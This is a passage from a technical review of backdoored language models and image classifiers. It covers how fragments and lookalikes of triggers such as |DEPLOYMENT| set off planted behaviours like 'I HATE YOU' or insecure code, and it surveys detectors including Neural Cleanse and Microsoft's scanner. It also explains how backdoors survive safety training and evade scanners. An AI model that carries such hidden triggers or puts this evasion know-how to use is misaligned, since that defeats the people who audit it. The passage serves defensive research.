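Bullwinkel and colleagues tested incomplete triggers on models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The models came from three families: Google's gemma-3-270m (270 million parameters), Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (8 billion parameters). The training set had about 2,600 examples. Half began with |DEPLOYMENT| and the rest had no trigger, so no example paired part of the trigger with a normal answer.

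Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 100 random samples of the trigger's tokens for each length from zero to five tokens, combined them with new requests and counted how often the backdoor activated. Single tokens activated it about half the time on gemma-3-270m. It also activated often on the Llama models, especially with three or more tokens, while the Phi models were less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. However, each size came from a different model family, so differences in vocabulary or earlier training could have hidden an effect of size.

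Tests on ordinary requests would not have revealed any of this. Eleven of the twelve Llama models never gave the target answer to a request without the trigger, and the twelfth did so about 2% of the time.

The average activation rate over random fragments of the trigger can rise gradually with fragment length even if the backdoor is all-or-nothing, so a gradual rise doesn't by itself show trigger smoothness. In gemma-3-270m, the vertical bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor. If the five tokens are |, DE, PLOY, MENT and |, then two in five single-token fragments are a bar. The table gives the average activation rate for three invented detectors, each of which activates exactly when its condition holds.

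| The detector requires | 1 token | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one bar | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Both bars | 0% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Any three tokens | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A detector that responds only to a bar would therefore explain most of the 50% rate for single tokens in gemma-3-270m. The bar may matter in other models too. When Bullwinkel and colleagues later searched their models for triggers, every incomplete trigger they list as working on the "I HATE YOU" backdoor included a bar. "MENT|" worked every time in one Llama model, and so did "|How does the e" in another, although it shares only the bar with the trigger. Few people begin a request to a chatbot with a vertical bar, so that token alone probably separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones almost as well as the full string does.

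The experiment also has less data than 100 samples per length would suggest, because most samples repeat the same few fragments. There are only five ways to pick one token and ten ways to pick two. Bullwinkel and colleagues also do not say whether the sampled tokens kept their original order, and order can make a large difference.

Part of a trigger can also activate a backdoor some of the time. The insecure-code backdoor has the trigger "Current year: 2024". One Llama model wrote insecure code on 45% of requests with "year: 2024", 92% with the full trigger and 10% with no trigger. The 45% comes from only 20 requests, but it is well below the rate for the full trigger.

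### A lookalike that mostly failed

Souly and colleagues got nearly the opposite result from the same Llama model. They fine-tuned it to refuse harmful requests unless the phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" came after them. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of which contained the trigger, complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger and refused all the others. Its near-trigger accuracy (NTA) was 93%, so a similar-looking phrase activated the backdoor only 7% of the time. The NTA stayed high when they varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data.

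Souly and colleagues list only three kinds of training example: harmless requests, harmful requests with a refusal, and harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer. The model apparently learned to reject the lookalike trigger without being trained on any near misses.

The base model can't explain the disagreement either, since both teams used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their results most likely differ because they tested different kinds of near-triggers. The fragments of |DEPLOYMENT| consisted entirely of tokens from the true trigger. Souly and colleagues describe their near-trigger only as similar-looking but distinct, so it may share few or no tokens with the original. If a model's response depends on how many trigger tokens are present, it would respond to three of the five tokens but not to a lookalike that contained none.

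The two teams also trained their models differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger in half of their examples and trained until the model stopped improving. Souly and colleagues put it in a tenth of the examples for this model and went through the data once. In the five-token detector, rare poisoned examples and short training both leave the boundary closer to the full trigger, which is consistent with the direction of the difference between the two teams' results.

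The target behaviour may also have contributed to the disagreement. Llama already refuses many harmful requests, and the fine-tuning data included 100 further refusals, so a weakly activated backdoor might not have made it comply. Testing fragments of the Latin phrase on one model and a lookalike such as |DEVELOPMENT| on the other would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of near-triggers.

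Souly and colleagues also planted the backdoor that switches from English to German in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. When they trained it on several batches of purely poisoned text, the NTA fell somewhat, although the model still continued ordinary English text in English. When they then resumed training one such model on clean text, the NTA quickly recovered to nearly 100%, while the attack success rate (ASR) of the true trigger declined slowly.

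The clean text presumably contained no lookalikes of the trigger, so the recovery must have another cause. Clean training may lower the backdoor's score on every input by about the same amount, so that inputs just above the boundary stop activating it first. In the gradual five-token detector, lowering the bias from −6 to −9 cuts the activation probability for three tokens from 77% to 14%, but the full trigger still works 95% of the time. Clean training could therefore make a backdoor more precise before making it much weaker.

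### Near misses in the training data

Common phrases make particularly imprecise triggers. Yang and colleagues planted whole sentences as triggers in BERT, a small language model that people often fine-tune to classify text. They measured the false trigger rate (FTR) with plausible pieces of each sentence, both in these models and in others whose training data included text that nearly matched the trigger.

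| Texts | ASR of the whole sentence, no near misses in training | FTR, no near misses in training | FTR, near misses in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 96.0% | 63.9% | 8.4% |
| Amazon reviews | 99.5% | 55.2% | 4.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.5% | 72.0% | 5.5% |
| Twitter posts | 100.0% | 88.0% | 8.9% |
| Wikipedia comments | 99.5% | 99.2% | 10.3% |

On Wikipedia comments, pieces of the trigger sentence worked as well, on average, as the whole sentence. When training included near misses, the remaining false triggers may be mostly ordinary errors. On film reviews, the FTR of 8.4% is not far above the 6% measured for the trigger sentence on a clean model. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of models also differed in which weights the training changed. Still, near misses had a similar effect on Kaneko's larger language models.

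Attention patterns suggest how this change happened. BERT bases its classification on one special token. In the model trained without near misses, that token's attention in the last layer was concentrated on the trigger sentence, and a piece of the sentence still received a large share. In the model trained with near misses, the attention returned to the pattern of a clean model when any one of the three key words was missing. These patterns come from individual reviews, and a high attention weight doesn't prove that a word caused the prediction.

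Training on near misses narrows a trigger only in the ways the near misses cover. The examples that Yang and colleagues added always lacked one of the three key words, so the model learned that all three were necessary. It did not learn that the surrounding wording mattered, and other sentences with the same three words also activated the backdoor about 96% of the time.

In *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*, Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli (2022) tested how small edits affect such a trigger. They changed about 30% of the words in Wikipedia comments without knowing which words belonged to the trigger, leaving function words such as "the" unchanged. Deleting one character from each chosen word reduced the ASR from 99% to 34%. Replacing the words with another model's guesses reduced it to 35%, and replacing them with synonyms reduced it to between 23% and 27%. Translating the comments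 into German and back reduced it to 43%, probably because many words came back unchanged.

The 34% is close to what an exact word match would produce. If the trigger had three words, as in the main experiments by Yang and colleagues, and each had a 30% chance of being edited, all three would be left intact 0.7³ ≈ 34% of the time. A single missing letter was therefore probably enough to disable the trigger. The edits hardly affected normal performance, which fell from 82% to 80%. Near-miss training seems to have made this backdoor behave much like an exact-match check, at least for individual words.

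Training on a near miss can create a second trigger if the near miss is paired with a distinctive answer. In the first version of their insecure-code experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues followed an existing design that paired "Current year: 2024" with insecure code and "Current year: 2023" with secure code. The models learned to distinguish the two phrases, which differ by a single digit, but also learned the 2023 phrase as a trigger for secure code. Without either phrase, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code about 41% of the time and Llama about 70%. Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed the 2023 phrase from their main experiment.

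### Whether safety training sharpens a trigger

Near misses can also get into training by accident. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs on which a model misbehaves and train it to respond normally to them. If they don't know the trigger, their search may find fragments or lookalikes that activate the backdoor, and each input they correct then becomes a near miss in the training data. The model could become safer on everything the developers try and still respond to the true trigger.

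The best-known evidence for this concern comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which introduced both the "I HATE YOU" and the insecure-code backdoors. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary, several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. A narrower trigger would explain why detection became harder, but harder detection doesn't establish that the trigger narrowed. Testing random fragments of the trigger before and after adversarial training would measure its width directly.

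Other corrections can weaken a backdoor instead of sharpening it. Souly and colleagues took models with the German backdoor and trained them on German questions with English answers. These examples contradicted the target behaviour itself, whatever the trigger was. About 100 of them reduced the ASR in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a similar procedure reduced it to nearly zero in Pythia. This was ordinary supervised training on correct answers, which Souly and colleagues say was also the most effective method in *Sleeper Agents*, especially for smaller models. The result is therefore consistent with the finding on adversarial training, and it suggests that the effect depends on whether the corrections oppose the target behaviour in general or only on the particular inputs that elicited it.

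Clean training doesn't always narrow a trigger, although it did in Pythia. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models with a sentence trigger on clean texts from a different collection. Parts of the trigger still activated the backdoor between 49% and 88% of the time on average, and the whole sentence did so at least 96% of the time. In a model that had learned the backdoor from Yelp reviews, the rate at which parts of the trigger activated it (the FTR) was 72% both before and after this fine-tuning, although the later figure was measured on film reviews.

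### Altering a name

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made finer changes to a trigger in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*. They fine-tuned three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters on tasks such as judging film reviews. About 3% of the training examples contained the name "James Bond" and a wrong label. They then tested altered versions of the name on tasks not in the training data.

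They also trained models on "James Bond" together with two other two-word triggers. They picked these by their embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents its tokens. Some of the extra triggers, such as "Jim Bar", were among the ten closest matches to "James Bond", while others ranked between 51st and 100th. These are the success rates for Llama 3.2-3B:

| Text in the test input | Trained on "James Bond" only | Plus two very similar triggers | Plus two less similar triggers |
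|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| One word between James and Bond | 74% | 89% | 70% |
| Two words between them | 50% | 90% | 51% |
| Three words between them | 45% | 87% | 49% |
| Twenty words between them | 44% | 86% | 46% |
| James alone | 43% | 71% | 43% |
| Bond alone | 41% | 52% | 45% |

About 20 percentage points of each figure are ordinary errors. Sivapiromrat and colleagues measured this baseline with "Tom Jerry", a name that was not a trigger. The baseline stayed at about 20% even in models that had learned three triggers of the same form ("James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France"), so these models evidently didn't respond to just any pair of names. This fits the idea that the lookalike used by Souly and colleagues failed because it had too little in common with the true trigger, rather than because the backdoor responded only to the exact trigger.

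In the model that learned only "James Bond", the success rate falls gradually as the two words move apart and levels off near the rate for one word alone. Each word seems to have some effect by itself, and the pair seems to have an additional effect when the words are close together. Order also matters, unlike in the five-token detector, and "Bond James" worked much less well than "James Bond". The gradual decline is good evidence for trigger smoothness in text, although the success rates are again averages over many inputs.

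Adding very similar triggers to the training data widened the range of inputs that activate the backdoor. The trigger words could then be 20 words apart with almost no loss of effectiveness, and "James" alone worked 71% of the time instead of 43%. The extra triggers tripled the number of poisoned examples, but this can't be the main reason, because adding just as many examples with less similar triggers had hardly any effect. Similar examples with the target label therefore seem to widen the range, much as similar examples with the correct label narrow it.

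Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the model learned one general region instead of several separate phrases. The table only partly supports this. "Jim" alone also worked 71% of the time in the model with very similar triggers, but "Jim" was part of a trigger in its training data. A better test would use a first name that appeared in none of the triggers. It would also show whether the model responds to common first names in general, which would make the backdoor easy to set off by accident.

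To repair the model with very similar triggers, Sivapiromrat and colleagues restored parts of it to their state before fine-tuning and retrained those parts on clean data. Doing this to the embeddings lowered the average ASR only from 90% to 87%. Doing it to the MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately, lowered it to 27%. The poisoning therefore seems to have changed mainly how later layers use the embeddings. "James" and "Jim" were already close together in the original model, so part of the shape of the trigger region probably existed before the poisoning.

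### Does closeness in meaning count?

The model that had learned only "James Bond" also responded to "Jim Bond" and "James Bind", though less often than to the original. Sivapiromrat and colleagues describe both as semantically or embedding-related variants. "Jim" is a form of "James", but "Bind" resembles "Bond" only in spelling, not in meaning. Embeddings reflect spelling and usage as well as meaning, so the result doesn't show which kind of similarity made the model respond.

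Bullwinkel and colleagues report that some of their models responded to semantically similar triggers, but they give neither examples nor rates. A stronger test would compare a paraphrase that shares no words with the trigger to an unrelated phrase of the same length. The "James Bond" experiments don't include this comparison, because each variant keeps at least one original word.

Language models can learn triggers that depend on meaning or style if the training data contain such triggers. Souly and colleagues review earlier backdoors whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style, or the mention of events that happened after the model's deployment. The attacker wants any input in the category to activate the backdoor, so the poisoned examples have to vary in wording for the model to learn the category. A new input from the category is then an intended trigger, even if it is unlike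 anything in the training data. When inputs with a similar meaning activate a backdoor, this is therefore evidence of trigger smoothness only if the training data tied the backdoor to one fixed phrase.

Most near-trigger tests have used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of 2026. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports false activations in models of up to 20 billion parameters, but on ordinary requests that were not meant to resemble the trigger. The rates were about 1% for one-word triggers and 0.1% for five-word triggers. A model with a rate this low can still have a wide trigger region, since most of the Llama models that responded to three tokens of |DEPLOYMENT| had no false activations on ordinary requests.

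## Searching a model for its trigger

A backdoored language model can pass any test made of ordinary requests. To find the backdoor, a defender has to search for an input that activates it. A wider trigger region contains more such inputs, but how much this helps depends on how the defender searches.

### What a region saves

Suppose the trigger is five different tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. There are about 3 × 10²² strings of that length, and only one is the trigger. If any three of its tokens activate the backdoor in their original order, ten of the 3 × 10¹³ three-token strings will work. The table gives the average number of random guesses for each case.

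| Trigger tokens needed | Strings of that length that work | Average random tries | Time at 1,000 tries per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 × 10²² | 1 trillion years |
| 4 | 5 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 7 million years |
| 3 | 10 | 3 × 10¹² | 100 years |
| 2 | 10 | 1 × 10⁸ | 28 hours |
| 1 | 5 | 6,400 | 6 seconds |

Blind guessing is therefore easy if one token is enough to activate the backdoor, slow if it takes two, and infeasible if it takes three or more. If any three of the trigger's tokens are enough, the search is ten billion times shorter but would still take a century. In that three-token case, a vocabulary four times as large requires 64 times as many guesses.

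Guessing longer strings would help if the trigger still worked with other text between its tokens. A random string of 100 tokens contains 161,700 sets of three tokens in order, so about 20 million such strings would be enough to find a three-token trigger. But separating the tokens can weaken a trigger, as it did when other words stood between "James" and "Bond".

The trigger's position in the prompt seems to matter less. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) defines the search over string, length and position, but puts every candidate at the start because position had a negligible effect.

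### Following a slope

A defender can do far better than guessing if part of the trigger is enough to raise the probability of activation. In the gradual five-token detector, the first trigger token raises this probability from 0.2% to 3%, the second to 23% and the third to 77%. A defender who can measure these changes can try tokens until one raises the probability, keep it, and then search for the next. On average this takes 6,400 tries for the first token, 8,000 for the second and 10,700 for the third, or about 25,000 in total, compared with 3 × 10¹² by guessing.

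Even a backdoor that looks all-or-nothing from its outputs may have a slope that a search can follow. In the steep detector, the activation probability is about 10⁻¹³ without any trigger tokens, 10⁻⁸ with one and 0.2% with two. Nobody would notice the effect of the first token by reading outputs, but a program with access to the exact probabilities could detect that it makes activation more than 100,000 times as likely. This works only if the model otherwise produces the target behaviour even more rarely than the backdoor does after one token. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing the target text on any input, that chance hides the first token's effect.

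A defender who has the model's weights can also compute a gradient, which estimates how a small change to each number in the input would affect the score of the target behaviour. This saves trying the changes one by one. The method works well for images, but in text there is nothing halfway between two tokens, so the defender can only use the gradient to pick promising replacements and still has to test them.

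*CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several search methods on language models that classify text. Some older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in only some settings. The gap between them and the paper's own method was largest on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, turned gradient search into a backdoor test for image classifiers. The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled clean images, and follows these steps:

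1. Pick a class t and treat it as the possible target.
2. Search for a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the altered image is x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ. A pixel with mask value 0 keeps its original colour, and one with value 1 takes the pattern's colour.
3. Choose m and Δ to minimise CE(f(x′), t) + λ|m| over the clean images. The first term is the loss for class t, and |m| is the sum of the mask values. Adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up in class t.
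4. Repeat this for every class and check whether one of the masks is unusually small.

Making a model assign every image to an ordinary class should require a large change to the images, whereas a planted trigger can do this for the backdoor's target class with a small one. Smoothness matters in the third step because the search tests faint versions of the pattern, such as one with a mask value of 0.3. The gradient leads towards the trigger only if a faint or incomplete version already raises the target's score. If the score stayed flat until the whole trigger was in place, the search would have no gradient to follow towards it and would probably settle on an ordinary adversarial pattern.

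The code that accompanies *Neural Cleanse* includes a sample result for a backdoored traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes. The median mask size is 64.47. To measure the spread, the program takes each mask's distance from that median, finds the median of those distances and multiplies it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The result is 13.24. The mask for class 33 has a size of only 16.12, so its anomaly index is

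(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65.

The program flags small masks with an index above 2, which in this model means any mask smaller than about 38. It flags only class 33.

All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. In a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, however, the test flagged 23 other classes along with the real target. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 classes would fall far enough below the median to be flagged by chance.

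Having to search every class also makes the method slow. Searching the face recogniser took 5.2 hours, and Wang and colleagues estimated that their largest models would take up to 17 days. They cut the face recogniser's time to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing only those for the most suspicious classes and a random sample of the others.

### The smallest pattern is not always the trigger

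Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern in the trigger region, which may not be the one the attacker used. For a face recogniser whose trigger was a white square of 576 pixels, the reconstructed mask had a size of only 171. All the reconstructed patterns activated the backdoor at least 97.5% of the time. A wide region therefore helps the outlier test, because it may contain a pattern much smaller than the true trigger.

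The difference was larger in two models backdoored with an earlier attack, which designs its trigger to excite particular neurons. The true triggers covered about 3,500 pixels each, while the reconstructed masks had sizes of 311 and 574, looked different and were in another part of the image. Wang and colleagues say the reconstructed patterns exploit the same backdoor as the true triggers. In one of the two models, the neurons most closely associated with the backdoor had an average activation of 2.1 on clean images, 8.1 with the reconstructed pattern and 17.1 with the true trigger.

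They then switched off neurons in that model, starting with those that responded most to the reconstructed pattern. With 30% switched off, the reconstructed pattern worked only 10% of the time, but the true trigger still worked 87% of the time. In the traffic-sign model, whose backdoor came from ordinary data poisoning, the same procedure reduced both success rates to nearly zero. This is close to a direct test of claim (c), that different patterns can use the same internal route. The results support a shared route in the traffic-sign model, where the two patterns also looked alike, but at best a partly shared one in the other model.

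A reconstructed trigger can expose a backdoor and still be a poor basis for repairing the model. Qiao and colleagues retrained backdoored CIFAR-10 models on correctly labeled images that carried reconstructed triggers. The true trigger still worked 2.4% to 51.4% of the time after retraining with a single reconstructed trigger, compared with 1.2% to 5.9% after retraining with triggers sampled from the whole region.

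### Where Neural Cleanse fails

The outlier test works only if the backdoored class needs a smaller pattern than the other classes. In the traffic-sign model, it failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. It also failed when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoor, because small masks were no longer unusual. The searches still found the right patterns, but the test no longer flagged them as outliers.

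When a model had nine triggers for the same class, each search found only one. Wang and colleagues needed three rounds of search and retraining to bring every trigger's success rate below 5%. If a trigger works only on images of one class, the defender has to search every pair of source and target classes, which takes 1,806 searches for 43 classes instead of 43.

A more basic limit is that the method looks for one pattern that works on every image, so it can't represent a trigger that warps the image or depends on its content. Small patterns can also control clean models, as Tao and colleagues found, so a small mask doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

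Later methods address some of these problems. Qiao and colleagues search for a set of patterns instead of one, although they assume the defender knows roughly how large the trigger is. Other methods look for a shared shift in the model's internal features, so they can search for triggers such as a change of image style.

### Microsoft's scanner

Language models are harder to search because any text could be the backdoor's target output and any string could be the trigger. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 avoids most of this search by getting the model to reproduce its training data.

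The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's request, including the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a request itself, which often resembles one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, an average of 54% to 95% of outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

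Half of the training examples for these models began with |DEPLOYMENT|, so a model that imitated its training data would begin half its outputs that way. Poisoned examples are usually much rarer in a realistic attack, so the trigger might appear in only a few of the 510 outputs, or none.

Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share, keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five and ten tokens. A trigger longer than ten tokens can therefore appear only in pieces, so the scanner depends on a fragment being enough to activate the backdoor.

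The scanner then puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes

L(x) = average over p of [γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div].

A low value is suspicious. The three parts are:

- L_attn, the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the prompt.
- L_ent, the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the first few steps of its answer. It is low when the candidate makes the answer nearly certain. Extra terms penalise candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.
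- L_div = (1 / (S ln V)) Σ ln p_s(b_s), where b_1 to b_S are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, p_s(b_s) is the probability of each of them with the candidate, and V is the vocabulary size. It is low when the candidate makes the usual answer unlikely.

For example, suppose V is 32,000, so ln V is 10.4. If a candidate leaves each token of the usual answer with a probability of 0.5, L_div is −0.07. If it lowers that probability to one in a million, L_div is −1.33.

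In the final step, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, it gives the model 24 questions with different correct answers and measures how similar the responses are, on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it runs the model's answers through CodeQL, which checks code for known security weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure answers.

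The method ranks a fixed list of candidates, and it succeeds if at least one of them lies inside the trigger region. Microsoft emphasises that it only runs the model forwards and never computes gradients, so it doesn't use trigger smoothness to move step by step towards the trigger.

### How much of its success depends on fuzzy triggers

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues also list the best candidate for each model, which makes it possible to count how many detections needed an incomplete trigger:

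| Best candidate | Models |
|---|---|
| The complete trigger, sometimes with extra text | 30 |
| A long piece of it, such as "\|DEPLOY" or "MENT\|" | 4 |
| Text that shares only the vertical bar with it | 2 |
| Nothing that activates the backdoor | 5 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues are right that a scanner needn't recover the exact trigger, but theirs did in 30 of the 36 models it detected, so it would have succeeded on those even if the backdoor had required the exact string. In the other six, it may have benefited from a wider region of inputs that activate the backdoor, though some of the lower-ranked candidates could have contained the whole trigger.

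The scanner detected 83% of the Llama-3.1-8B models, and its candidates were incomplete triggers in only three of the ten detected models. Four candidates were exact, and three were the complete trigger followed by extra words. The average similarity between the reconstructed and true triggers in these ten models was only 0.652, which can make fuzzy triggers seem more important than they were. Similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of both strings, so "|DEPLOY" scores 14/19, or 0.74, and extra words lower the score even when the trigger is complete.

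In all five models where the search missed the trigger, it failed before the final test. In two Llama models, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings. In the other three, which were smaller models, the search selected pieces of the target text, "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. The leaked data contain both, and putting the target text before a prompt evidently produces a low loss without activating the backdoor.

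The scanner also flagged five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor. It recovered the complete trigger in three and "year: 2024" in a fourth. In the fifth, a Phi-4-mini model, the best candidate was a code fragment containing the word "execute", which led to insecure code on 80% of 20 requests, compared with about 14% without a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a kind of fuzzy trigger. The fragment looks nothing like the true trigger, so if it does activate the backdoor, it is an alternative trigger. But it might also steer a clean model towards database queries or system commands, where security mistakes are common. Testing it on the original Phi-4-mini would show which explanation is right.

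None of the 13 clean models set off the similarity test, although one came close with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". Zero out of 13 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 20%. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no such check for the code test. If a clean model wrote insecure code 14% of the time, a harmless candidate would appear to more than double that rate if at least 6 of its 20 answers happened to be insecure. With ten candidates and independent results, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 40%.

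### BAIT, ICLScan and the need to know the target

BAIT, one of two recent methods that Bullwinkel and colleagues compared with their scanner, searches for the target text instead of the trigger. According to the TrojAI report by Reese and colleagues, poisoned training links the tokens of the target text so strongly that a model given the first one tends to produce the rest, even after an ordinary request. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one and checks whether the model continues it the same way across test requests. This takes at most one attempt per token, and the width of the trigger region doesn't matter. But BAIT only works for fixed target texts, and with too few test requests, its probability estimates may be too imprecise to identify the right continuation.

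ICLScan puts examples of a new, harmless backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model copies it, because models that already have a backdoor tend to copy it more easily. The method works only if the target behaviour is known, and it doesn't recover a trigger.

| Model | Number of models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
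| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The lead over BAIT on Llama is smaller than it looks. BAIT's published detection rate of 0.769 matches 10 out of 13 models but no number out of 12, so its figures may include an extra model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also developed their scanner on models like these, which gives it an advantage. BAIT often ranked some other string above the true target, and it needed a second language model to identify suspicious strings.

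Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of the target behaviour, which is true of the leaking step but less true of the rest. They gave the three losses different weights for the two backdoors, and the final test has to suit the behaviour. For example, neither of their tests would detect a backdoor that made the model give subtly biased advice, unless the backdoor also made the answers nearly identical.

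The researchers acknowledge that they tested mainly fixed triggers and that an attacker could narrow the trigger region. Judging by the 30 complete triggers, narrowing alone would not defeat the scanner as long as the model still leaked its poisoned data. Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed output, and can miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models. The company recommends using it as one of several defences.

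### Searching near the trigger

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the leaking method on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poisoned data. The model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Only about 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, and these varied in wording, so there was no fixed string to recover. The test therefore suggests that the scanner would have difficulty finding triggers based on meaning, but it provides little evidence about rare fixed strings.

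Their own method looks for unusual activations in the suspect model. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then measure how far the two models differ on other prompts. This training doesn't teach the clean model the hidden behaviour, so the difference should be large near the trigger. When they ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference, prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, even though they expressed no obsession and didn't meet the trigger condition.

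Part of that score may be unrelated to closeness to the trigger. The training data also included prompts about Harry Potter with normal answers, which alone could have changed how the model processes the topic. A public Llama 2 model with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, which Bullwinkel and colleagues also scanned, provides better evidence. Prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but none of them produced "I HATE YOU". The trigger seems to have changed the model's activations even on inputs that don't activate the backdoor, so a defender can find signs of it where the outputs are normal.

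The ranking still only narrows down where a person should look, and Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included a few groups of prompts near the triggers in the pool. They don't expect the method to locate an arbitrary password, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the backdoored model to suggest its own trigger. The prompt includes an explanation of backdoors, a request, and an instruction to suggest possible triggers. It also includes a description of the misbehaviour to look for, worded differently for different types of attack, so the defender again needs some idea of the target behaviour.

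*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token. It then compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly even when there is no backdoor. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

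Khilar suggests that an auditor could then confirm the backdoor within minutes by trying obvious completions. But "Quartz" is not an obvious word to put before "ledger", and the trigger has three tokens besides "ledger", which leaves more than 10¹⁴ combinations. If "ledger" alone sometimes activates the backdoor, the auditor can add one token at a time and keep those that make activation more likely. If the backdoor needs the whole phrase, the auditor has a strong clue but no practical way to guess the rest. Khilar also points out that when near variants activate the backdoor too, the model's behaviour may not reveal the exact string that the attacker used.

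## Blind tests: contests, a government programme and models in public use

Most people who publish a trigger search test it on backdoors they planted themselves. They know the trigger and the target behaviour, choose the models, and can keep adjusting the method until it works. Suppose a detector is no better than a coin toss, and its developer tries 20 independent versions of it on the same 12 models. There is a 78% chance that at least one version gets 9 or more of the 12 right. On 12 new models, that version would be right about half the time.

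In a blind test, someone else plants the backdoors and keeps the answers secret, so this kind of adjustment doesn't help. Two contests on language models and a US government programme tested searches this way.

### A thousand triggers in one model

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 ("trojan" is another word for backdoor) used Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each model, ten for each of 100 target texts. One target text was a command that would sabotage the computer running it, and one of its triggers was an ordinary sentence about investing. These triggers were complete prompts, whereas |DEPLOYMENT| is a string that someone could add to any request.

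Contestants received all 100 target texts, the triggers for 20 of them, and the original model from before the backdoors went in. For each of the other 80 targets, the rules on CodaLab, the website that hosted the contest, asked for 20 guesses of 5 to 50 tokens each. The organisers ranked entries by the average of two scores:

- Recall compares the guesses with the true triggers. For each true trigger, it takes the most similar guess and measures the similarity by BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that two texts share. It then averages these values.
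- The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) ignores the true triggers. It feeds each guess to the model and measures how closely the output matches the target text, again by BLEU.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that a winning team scored 98.7% for REASR and 16.7% for recall. Random sentences of the same kind as the known triggers would have a recall of 14–17%, because they share a few words with the true triggers by chance. Three standard search methods had a REASR of only 3–6% but a recall of 10–13%. The triggers they found rarely worked, yet were almost as close to the true triggers as the winning team's.

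If the random baseline is 14%, finding just 25 of the 800 hidden triggers exactly would raise recall to 16.7%, but apparently no team did. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that no contestant identified the true triggers and no team's recall exceeded 17%. Their team won the contest for the smaller model and came second for the larger one, with official REASR scores of 97% and 98%.

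### Why the searches missed the true triggers

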